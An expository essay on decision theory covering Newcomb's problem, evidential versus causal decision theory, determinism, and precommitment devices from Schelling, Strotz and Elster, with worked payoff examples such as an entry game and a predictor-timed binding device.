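# Precommitment, determinism and prediction: which of an agent's later acts are still choices

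## Options, environment and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most textbook problems presuppose that the agent really has a choice among the listed acts. This is doubtful in some problems, because the act seems settled before the agent begins to deliberate, and somebody may even have predicted it and acted on the prediction. Such cases have divided decision theorists since 1969. They also connect to an older debate in the philosophy of action about what makes an act up to the person who performs it.

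### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has options, which are the acts the agent can choose, and states, which are ways the world might be, described so that exactly one of them is actual. An option and a state together give an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The usual advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

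A decision theory can give bad advice if the possible states are divided carelessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as fixed when studying would change it.

The environment is everything that a decision problem treats as given rather than chosen. It includes the weather, the past, other people's conduct and, less obviously, much of what the agent itself does. On a common view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the rule of maximizing utility applies only to options in the agent's direct control, meaning those it can adopt immediately and at will. Nobody can adopt a whole sequence of acts this way, because each act has to wait for its time. On this view, for a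 person deciding today, next week's act is something to forecast or influence, much like next week's traffic. People often dispute which of an agent's own acts count as options and which belong to the environment.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea a precise form in 1981. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of which outcome each option would bring about. The student might consider three: he would pass only if he studied, he would pass either way, or he would fail either way. He does not choose which of these is true, so he may safely hold each one fixed and weigh it by its probability. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis and A for an option, Lewis's formula is:

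EU(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K) × U(K and A)

Studying is the better option under the first hypothesis and wastes a little effort under the other two, which is how the problem looked before the student's argument.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate centers on a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor is a party that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. In this case, the predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases, the figure used in *Characterising Decision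 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), and the agent knows all of this.

| | Opaque box full (predictor forecast one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out some further conditions for the problem. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and this thinking cannot affect their contents. The agent cares only about the money from this one round. The predictor's accuracy must hold for this agent in particular, whichever option it takes, so the agent should know nothing about itself that gives it reason to expect the predictor to be more or less accurate.

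That last condition is easy to break. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant just one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, which means she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an option by the outcomes to be expected given that the agent chooses it. If the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. If it takes both, there is a 99% chance that the box is empty. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, the values are:

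- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an option by what it would bring about, holding fixed what the agent cannot influence. The contents of the opaque box are beyond influence by now. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
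- both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

In the causal calculation, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability p that the box is full. Both theories use the same payoffs and the same record for the predictor, but they differ on that probability. Evidential decision theory sets it at 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if the agent takes both, while causal decision theory uses the same p for either option.

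### Dominance, and the richer one-boxers

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing by dominance, without any arithmetic. One option dominates another if it gives a better outcome in every state, and in the table two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column. The agent's choice cannot change whether the money is there, so the agent should take both boxes.

However, the student with the exam also had a dominance argument, and his was bad. Readers of *Scientific American* made much the same complaint when Martin Gardner's column presented the problem in 1973. Nozick went through their letters for a follow-up, Gardner and Nozick's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Many held that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if the probabilities of the states are the same whichever option the agent takes, and here they are not. Redefining the states as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor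 is wrong" restores the independence, but then neither option dominates, since one-boxing does better in the first state and two-boxing in the second.

For the causal theorist, the environment is the contents of the box rather than the correctness of the forecast. The contents were in place beforehand, and given those contents, the agent's choice makes the forecast right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calculates expected utility with the correctness of the forecast as the state, using causal probabilities, and two-boxing still comes out ahead.

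Nozick answered the readers with a parallel case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and whoever inherits the gene for it also inherits a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. The dominance argument therefore fails only if the option influences the state, and it is not enough that the state's probability differs between options.

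The example is persuasive about the gene, but it is less clear that it carries over to the boxes. Nozick himself warned against using an easy case to settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Yudkowsky (2010) thinks he has found such a difference in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent who could irrevocably resolve to one-box before the forecast would cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas no resolution can cause anyone to lack a gene.

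One-boxers reply more bluntly that they end up richer. On the figures above, they leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. Two-boxers do not dispute the averages. As Nozick pointed out, they expect to go home with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is best. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two, while the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

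Two-boxers dispute the comparison. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer protests that the one-boxer simply had more money in front of her. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, made the point more carefully. He argued that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what a given individual would get from each option. Someone who finds $1,000,000 in the box would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and one-boxers' greater wealth is no reason to take one box.

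Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers cannot design a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor richly rewards people who choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. Once the predictor convincingly announces a reward for those it expects to make a certain choice, making that choice becomes good news, so EDT recommends it. Two-boxers therefore cannot embarrass their opponents in the same way, but this also suggests that comparing average winnings was never a neutral test between the theories. The disagreement comes down to whether we should judge a choice by what others got by choosing differently or by what this agent would have got.

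### Reliable and perfect predictors

The conflict arises even when the predictor's accuracy is far below 99%. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which means R > 0.5005. Nozick supposed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and anyone who follows EDT consistently should take one box even at 0.51.

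A predictor can be modestly accurate using ordinary methods. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and looks up what members of each category have mostly done. He favours taking both boxes in these realistic cases. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

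A perfect predictor, unlike a very good one, cannot be wrong. In Yudkowsky's telling the agent has watched a thousand predictions, all of them correct, but even a run that long does not establish that the predictor is perfect. If the predictor really cannot err, two outcomes in the table never occur: taking one box and finding it empty, and taking both and leaving with $1,001,000. Some philosophers conclude that the agent is then choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and that one-boxing is plainly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees and follows Howard Sobel, on the grounds that a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. That reply depends on an outcome that never happens under the terms of the problem. With a 99% predictor the same outcome is merely rare, which makes the causal theorist's comparison easier to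 accept.

### Determinism

Determinism is neither necessary for a perfect predictor nor sufficient to make everyone predictable. It is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* understands "fixes" as logical entailment. For example, if determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws might entail that a man called Ted will go to the fridge for a beer during a football game many decades later. *What is Determinism?* criticizes this standard formulation and holds that a proper definition must also mention natural necessity. In many physical theories the entailment also runs backwards, so the present state fixes the past.

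Determinism differs from both fatalism and predictability. Fatalism holds that certain things will happen whatever anyone does, but if Ted's going to the fridge is determined, it may well be determined through his thirst and his decision. As for predictability, a finite predictor inside the world could lack the computing power to forecast a deterministic system, and parts of an indeterministic world could be easy to forecast. Gardner and Nozick add that a predictor might, at least in principle, see ahead in time to an act that nothing had caused.

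### Acts that seem already settled

There are three ways an act may seem to stop being up to the agent before the agent performs it. One is precommitment, or binding, in which the agent does something now that fixes a later act or changes its payoffs. When the time comes, the alternative may be gone, or its consequences may be too bad to consider.

If determinism is true, the laws of physics and facts from before the agent's birth together determine whether it will take one box or two, even though nobody has prevented it from taking either.

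The remaining way to predict an agent's choice is to run the agent in advance. This works when the agent is a deterministic program, because its code and input determine its output. Anyone with a copy can run it on the same input and see what it will choose.

If an agent's act is already fixed, it is unclear what is left to choose or what advice a theory of choice can give. J. L. Mackie thought the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the agent's previous character determines the choice, though Neal reports that he softened this view for cases where character does not rigidly determine it. Nozick was unmoved by readers who said that predictability rules out choice, since the predictor apparently predicts choices. Isaac Levi objected to both EDT and CDT because they let agents assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, which he held agents cannot do. James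 Joyce replied that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the earlier evidence, because her decision is itself new evidence about what she will do.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) models an agent as a set of background factors which, together with the model's equations, determine everything about the agent, including its act. To find what a different act would bring about, the causal decision theorist deletes the equation that produces the act, inserts the different act, and leaves everything upstream unchanged. The method of calculation is clear, but if the deleted equation stands for the laws of nature and the upstream factors are the actual past, it describes an act that this past and these laws rule out.

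## How a binding commitment removes a later choice

A decision tree shows choices in the order they come up. Each choice point has a branch for every option, and each path through the tree ends in a payoff. A precommitment early in the tree lowers the payoff at the end of a later branch or removes that branch.

The social theorist Jon Elster notes in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) that most people would rather have more money than less and a wider choice of jobs than a narrower one. It is therefore not obvious why anyone would want to give up a later choice. Two articles from 1956 described exceptions, one involving an opponent in bargaining and the other the agent's own later self.

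### Binding oneself against an opponent

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. If the buyer says he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller, who knows his real limit, has no reason to believe him, since he would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. The seller can see this and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A forfeit of $4,000 would have been enough, because the buyer would gain less than that at any price above $16,000.

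Schelling put forward the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he traces the idea to graduate school, where he read reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book.

Sometimes a threatener only informs the other side of what it would do anyway. Other threats are to do something the threatener would have no reason to do once the threat had failed, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A union gains from the threat but not from the strike, so it has reason to bind itself to strike and hope it never has to. Schelling suggests that union officials may bind the union by stirring up its members before the talks, until the negotiators would lose their positions if they settled for less.

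He compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before a collision, each driver has a last moment at which he could still prevent it, and one driver's moment may pass before the other's. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees this, the other is left with the last clear chance and has to yield.

Both drivers may try to bind themselves this way. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If a buyer and seller there know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if they negotiate by letter, each may sign an offer before receiving the other's, and then there is no sale at any price.

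People can also be harmed by having no way to bind themselves. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but fear that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly give up the option of informing, but a promise does little to bind him once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to something, or even do something in front of the kidnapper, that would expose him to blackmail. He could still inform after his release, but he would risk having his secret revealed.

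### Binding oneself against a later self

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over time. The consumer may abandon the plan even if everything turns out as he expected, because he gives less weight to pleasures that are further away, and they get closer as time passes.

Suppose a person values a reward at its size divided by one plus the number of days he has to wait for it. He can have 60 on a certain day or 100 the day after. Ten days before the smaller reward, he values it at 60/11, or about 5.5, and the larger one at 100/12, or about 8.3, so he plans to wait for the larger. When the day comes, he values the smaller reward at 60 and the larger at only 100/2, or 50, so he takes the smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological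 research suggests that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way.

Strotz showed that the consumer in his model keeps to his plans only if each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Someone who reduced a reward's value by 10% for each day of delay would always prefer the larger reward of 100. On the last day, he would still value it at 90 and the smaller reward at 60.

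A consumer who notices that he keeps abandoning his plans can precommit himself, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty", or he can settle for the best plan that he will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Strotz thought precommitment was common. His examples were savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He expected people to regret such arrangements later, at least for a while, since otherwise the arrangements would have been pointless. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities will come up, and they will even pay to keep their options open.

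Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Elster made this the standard example of self-binding. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) reports his definition, on which an agent binds herself if she acts now to leave herself only some of the options she would otherwise have later. The binding act must also demand less of her than doing the right thing later without it. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster also includes attaching penalties to options, making them available only after a delay, and keeping oneself from finding out that they exist.

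### Penalties, locks and resolutions

Elster's definition fits the ropes but not Schelling's bet. A buyer who has made the bet can still pay $19,000, and if he falls in love with the house, he may decide it is worth losing the $5,000. A penalty lowers an option's payoff but leaves the option open. It works only while it exceeds what the agent could gain by breaking the commitment, and that gain may grow after the agent has set the penalty.

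A physical lock or an automatic mechanism removes the option. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver who cannot open the truck, however frightened the driver is.

A resolution is a decision made ahead of time, and on its face it neither changes a payoff nor removes an option. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses works in an office in Troy and lives in the suburb of Ithaca. On his way home he will pass a bar called the Sirens, and he expects that when his friends call out to him, he will prefer their company to dinner with Penelope. He decides in advance to go home. When his friends call, he can still go into the bar, and the beer costs the same as before.

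The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision removes the option of acting otherwise. Once Ulysses has decided to go home instead of to the bar, he can only go home. Verbeek objects that this explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when the question was why he should not. If Shapiro were right, weakness of will would be easy to cure, since anyone who truly decided to do the right thing would always do it. And if Ulysses spent the evening drinking, Shapiro would have to say that Ulysses had never really decided to go home, so nobody could fault him for going back on his decision.

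Verbeek prefers the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, on which a plan makes some options inadmissible without making them impossible. Both branches stay in the decision tree, but Ulysses has a reason not to take one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can follow such a plan against its present preferences. Andreou points out in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if it can, burdensome commitment devices may be unnecessary for anyone who is not irrationally irresolute.

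Breaking a resolution can also carry a penalty once other people know about it. Schelling's buyer would not need the bet if he declared his $16,000 limit so publicly that exceeding it would do intolerable damage to his reputation.

### An entry game

A standard example from economics shows how these devices work. An incumbent firm has a market to itself and gets 10 if a rival stays out. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market and get 5, or fight it with a price war and get -1. The rival makes money if the incumbent accommodates and loses money if the incumbent fights.

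Solving such a tree starts at the end. After the rival has entered, the incumbent gets 5 if it accommodates and -1 if it fights, so it accommodates. The rival can work this out in advance, so it enters. If the incumbent merely announces that it will fight, the rival still enters, because the incumbent would face the same payoffs after entry.

Now suppose that, before the rival decides, the incumbent can sign a contract to forfeit a sum F to a third party if it accommodates. Accommodating is then worth 5 − F, and fighting is better if

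−1 > 5 − F, which means F > 6.

At exactly 6, the incumbent is indifferent. It could instead install a system that automatically cuts prices when a rival enters and that nobody at the firm can override.

| Incumbent's earlier step | Payoff from accommodating | Payoff from fighting | After the rival enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | -1 | Accommodates |
| Forfeit of 4 | 1 | -1 | Accommodates and pays the forfeit |
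| Forfeit of 7 | -2 | -1 | Fights |
| Automatic price cut | Not available | -1 | Has nothing to choose |
| Private resolution to fight | 5 | -1 | Disputed |

The forfeit of 4 leaves the incumbent worse off than no forfeit, because the rival still enters and the incumbent ends up with 1 instead of 5. With a forfeit of 7 or the automatic price cut, a rival that understands the situation stays out, and the incumbent gets 10 without paying a forfeit or fighting a price war.

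The rival might enter anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the incumbent or does not mind losing money. The incumbent then gets -1 instead of the 5 it would have had without the device. If it installed the automatic system, the price war begins without any further decision. Under the contract with the forfeit of 7, the incumbent still has a choice, and it fights because not fighting would get it -2.

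Schelling observes that at this stage the threat has lost its purpose and both sides would like to undo the commitment. They may still fail, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and each side prefers a different one. If the third party would release the incumbent for any price below 6, the incumbent should pay it and accommodate. The incumbent can't make such a bargain if the commitment is a mechanism that nobody can stop.

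The decision to bind therefore has to account for the risk of entry. Let q be the probability that the rival enters despite an effective device. Binding has an expected value of 10(1 − q) − q, or 10 − 11q, compared with a certain 5 without it. Binding is better if q is below 5/11, or about 45%.

### The later self as part of the environment

When the incumbent signs the contract, it chooses to sign but only forecasts that it will fight if the rival enters. In Lewis's terms, its forecasts about its own conduct and the rival's are both part of a dependency hypothesis.

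A farmer plans around the weather in much the same way. On Monday he cannot choose whether it will rain on Friday, but he can get the hay in. Unlike the farmer, someone who expects to be tempted on Friday can often change what he is forecasting by altering Friday's options or payoffs.

On Monday, a person with no binding commitment treats their Friday act as part of the environment, something to predict. On Friday it is an option again, and they have to decide whether to take it. A penalty leaves them that option but makes its payoff worse. A lock removes the option, so by Friday the act is as settled for them as the weather is for a farmer.

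A person can plan around his later self without a commitment device. Strotz's consistent planner treats his own future disobedience as a constraint on what he can achieve, like his budget. Later economists, among them Peter Hammond in the 1970s, called such a planner sophisticated, in contrast to a naive planner, who takes no account of his later changes of mind.

A numerical example illustrates the difference between sophisticated planning and binding. Suppose Ulysses, leaving the office, assigns a value of 5 to an evening at home, 8 to one beer before going home, and 1 to a whole evening in the bar. He knows that after one beer he will want to stay.

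- If he is naive, he goes in for one beer and stays all evening, which he had valued at 1.
- If he is sophisticated, he predicts this, gives up the idea of a single beer and goes straight home, for 5.
- If he can also get a colleague to drag him out after one beer, at a cost of 1 to himself, he can have the beer and end up with 7.

Foresight alone lets Ulysses avoid the worst evening but not reach the best one. It rules out plans he would not carry out, and paying the colleague makes one of those plans achievable. Binding is a branch of a decision tree, while sophisticated choice is a way of working backwards through any such tree. Presenting the two as rival strategies is a little misleading, because Ulysses needs his forecast even to see that the colleague is worth paying.

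Schwarz notes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that an agent can often predict what a rational later self would do, but not when two options would both be rational. *Ulysses’ will* models self-binding as a sequential game whose players are the same self at different times, each with limited control over the game's structure. On this analysis, using outside constraints is a form of self-control, though not of willpower.

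### Where advice applies

Telling a man tied to a mast not to steer for the rocks is pointless. We can still ask whether he was wise to have himself tied up and whether the crew tied him securely. Similarly, we may blame a driver for speeding up until he could not stop, but it would be strange to blame him separately for not stopping.

The incumbent with the automatic price cut is in the same position. A critic who calls the price war irrational because 5 is better than -1 is comparing options the incumbent no longer has. The criticism could only apply to the decision to install the system, and even then a bad result doesn't prove the decision was bad, since the risk may have been worth taking.

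If the incumbent has agreed to a forfeit, an adviser can still give it advice after the rival enters. The incumbent should take the contract as given and compare the remaining payoffs, or try to buy its way out. A resolution leaves all the original options and payoffs in place, so what to do is fully open. An adviser who thinks that only present preferences count will tell Ulysses to join his friends, and one who follows Verbeek will tell him to go home.

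Advising an agent about the earlier step is difficult because the earlier and later selves disagree, and it is not clear why the adviser should side with the earlier one. In Verbeek's main case, Ulysses will still have his reason when he is outside the bar, but his preference will have changed. A commitment device would therefore protect him against a choice that the orthodox theory calls rational.

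Verbeek compares Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that older boys change their minds. Mark should not resolve to avoid girls for life. He has no reason to distrust his later judgment, because what is good for him will itself change, whereas Ulysses has reason to fear a last-minute mistake. This seems right about both of them, but the case for binding then depends on the earlier self's judgment about which self sees more clearly.

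Strotz was less confident that the question has an answer. He thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and doubted that respecting the consumer's wishes means anything when those individuals want different things. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future if the decisions apply to a period starting, say, a couple of years from now, so that no present pleasure is at stake.

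Even good advice to bind oneself may be hard to follow. Andreou points out that suitable commitment devices can be hard to identify or obtain, and that a persistent procrastinator may put off looking for one. Failing to bind himself therefore does not show that he was insincere about wanting to change.

### Commitments that fail or go unseen

The seller in Schelling's example has a way to undo the buyer's commitment. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. To prevent this, the buyer could bet with someone who is expensive to reach, or with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

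Vague terms also weaken a commitment. If somebody has to judge whether a breach is serious enough to punish, both sides know in advance that they will share an interest in overlooking it. Schelling therefore recommends tying a threat to visible acts, even arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. This announcement was not very credible because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid.

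Ulysses also depended on his crew, who could have untied him or steered for the Sirens themselves, so he stopped their ears with wax. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster recalls this detail while revising his earlier view that people use constitutions to bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than what he had believed.

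A device that may fail can leave its owner worse off than no device. Suppose the incumbent's system works with probability h, and the incumbent accommodates if it fails. If the rival gains 4 from accommodation and loses 2 in a price war, its expected gain from entering is 4(1 − h) − 2h, or 4 − 6h, so it stays out if h is above 2/3. A system that works three times out of four therefore deters entry as well as a perfect one. If the system works only half the time, the rival enters, and the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, compared with 5 if it had installed nothing.

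In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur studies bargaining in which both sides can try to commit themselves, but either commitment may fail. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, which divides the gains from agreement according to a weight for each side.

Deterrence depends entirely on whether the rival believes the system is real. If the incumbent keeps a reliable system secret, the rival enters expecting a share of the market, and the incumbent gets -1. A dummy system that the rival believes in would bring the incumbent the full 10, and if the rival entered anyway, the incumbent could still accommodate and get 5. The advantage of a real commitment is that it is easier to prove something true than something false, as Schelling says of claims in general.

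A person can avoid being threatened by making himself hard to reach, since there is no reason to threaten someone who cannot receive the threat. But he has to be unreachable before the other side commits itself. After that, the other side is bound by its threat even if he never receives it.

Self-control does not require such an audience. The ropes hold Ulysses whether or not the Sirens know about them. Newcomb's predictor needs to know what the agent will do, but it may not need a public sign. Chris_Leong argues on the forum LessWrong that a precommitment to one-box is enough to get the million as long as the predictor can read it.

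## Binding oneself before and after a prediction

A commitment to take one box helps only if it is in place before the predictor studies the agent. Suppose Anna, who follows causal decision theory, learns on Monday that a predictor will study her on Tuesday and then either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. She will choose on Friday, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Anna knows she will take both boxes on Friday. She can buy a device that would stop her from touching the clear box.

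### What the device is worth

Without the device, Anna would take both boxes and could expect $11,000. With it, she would take one box and could expect $990,000. Her choice on Friday comes too late to influence the forecast, but buying the device on Monday does influence it. Causal decision theory therefore implies that she should pay up to 990,000 − 11,000 = $979,000 for the device. A follower of evidential decision theory would pay nothing, because she expects to take one box anyway.

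On Wednesday Anna should refuse the device even as a gift, because the causal argument for taking both boxes now applies. Whatever her probability p that the opaque box is full, the device's only effect would be to cost her the $1,000 in the clear box. If she is already wearing it, she should pay up to $1,000 to get it off.

If the shop removes devices on Friday for $600, a good predictor will foresee that Anna will pay the $600 to collect $1,000 from the clear box, and will probably leave the opaque box empty. The device helps her only if getting out of it costs more than $1,000. A bet like the one Schelling's buyer made would work just as well. If Anna stands to forfeit $1,001 by taking both boxes, and nobody will release her for less than $1,000, she will take only the opaque box and never have to pay. The bet is worth $979,000 to her.

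Now suppose the device holds with probability q, and the predictor can foresee whether it will hold, perhaps by noticing a faulty catch. Anna can expect $990,000 if it is going to hold and $11,000 if it isn't:

q × 990,000 + (1 − q) × 11,000 = 11,000 + q × 979,000

The device is therefore worth q × $979,000.

| Device offered | With the device | Without it | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
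| Monday, certain to hold | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| Monday, holds half the time | $500,500 | $11,000 | $489,500 |
| Monday, holds one time in a hundred | $20,790 | $11,000 | $9,790 |
| Wednesday, certain to hold | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Nothing; she would pay $1,000 to avoid it |

The incumbent firm with the automatic price cut was worse off with a system that worked half the time than with no system. Its rival knew only the odds, whereas Anna's predictor knows whether her device will hold. A predictor that knew only the odds could be much harsher. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, recalls a condition from Nozick's original problem: the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomizes. If an infallible predictor treats a device that might fail as randomizing, it leaves the box empty for any q below 1. Anna then gets nothing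 if the device holds and $1,000 if it fails. Without the device, she would have been sure of the $1,000.

Anna may also be unsure whether the predictor has looked yet. If c is her probability that it has not, a reliable device gains her $979,000 with probability c and costs her $1,000 with probability 1 − c. She should therefore accept the device if it is free and c is above 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand.

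### One problem or two

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to taking one box before the prediction should do so. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a LessWrong post, describes a version in which people submit a program in advance to make the choice for them. Supporters of one-boxing and of two-boxing would both submit a program that takes one box.

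This agreement may explain part of the appeal of one-boxing. Schwarz noticed that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes used the reasoning of evidential decision theory. Their argument was that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. That is a good argument before the prediction is made, but in most versions of the problem the agent is asked to choose after it.

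Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, bases a solution on this distinction. He divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gained the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box and should commit itself to taking one box. In the second, it should take both. The first stage ends once the predictor has its information, even if it has not yet filled the box. If the predictor scans Anna on Tuesday morning and fills the box on Thursday, a device she buys on Wednesday to bind herself comes too late.

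Burgess argues for taking both boxes in the second stage on the basis of the evidence the agent has while deliberating. The one-boxer's figure of $990,000 relies on evidence that the agent would have only if she took one box, and that evidence is still hypothetical while she is deciding. Taking both boxes is the better choice on the evidence she actually has, whatever it is.

Economists call this pattern a problem of time consistency. A plan is time-consistent if the planner still has reason to follow it when each step comes. Weber reports an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which the public forms an expectation before a government decides whether to expand the money supply.

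| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government does not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands | More employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

The government ranks the outcomes as the chooser does in Newcomb's problem, with the public as the predictor. Expansion is better for the government whatever the public expects, so the government expands, the public expects it to, and the result is inflation. If the government could bind itself not to expand, the public would expect that, and the government would get its second-best outcome.

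In Weber's own solution, the agent thinks there is some probability that the predictor will see the choice and can still adjust the opaque box. Taking only that box then gains $1,000,000 with that probability and gives up $1,000 for certain, so it is better if the probability is above 0.1%. A causal decision theorist can accept this because the choice may influence the contents. The reasoning does not apply to an agent who is sure that the contents will not change.

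Dividing the problem in two also leaves open what someone should do on Friday if she never had a device, perhaps because she first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a version in which the predictor acts before the agent is born, so she has no first stage. Burgess gives such a person the same advice causal decision theorists had always given, which will not persuade one-boxers. She would have done well to bind herself, but that does not settle whether she should now act as if she had.

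Schwarz thinks the Monday advice settles little, because a person who commits herself turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. On Friday she takes one box without deciding to. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, but a rational person might still end up taking one.

### Agents who lose because they cannot bind themselves

Being unable to bind oneself can be disastrous even when there is no predictor. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within an hour. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a total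 of 1, and expulsion is worth −10.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking the present piece will not influence what she does about later ones. If she is going to take finitely many others, taking this piece gains her something and loses her nothing. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will lose Eden anyway and is better off with the extra piece. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all. She gains 1 from the apple and loses 10 with Eden, which leaves her at −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her at 0.

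If Eve could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in the garden. A plan she can revoke does not help, because once she has eaten the million pieces, she has the same reason to take the next one as she had to take the first.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rational throughout. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece solely in her interests. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he serves her best by saying yes to piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser and his own piece, so none of them has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people who cannot bind themselves may be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

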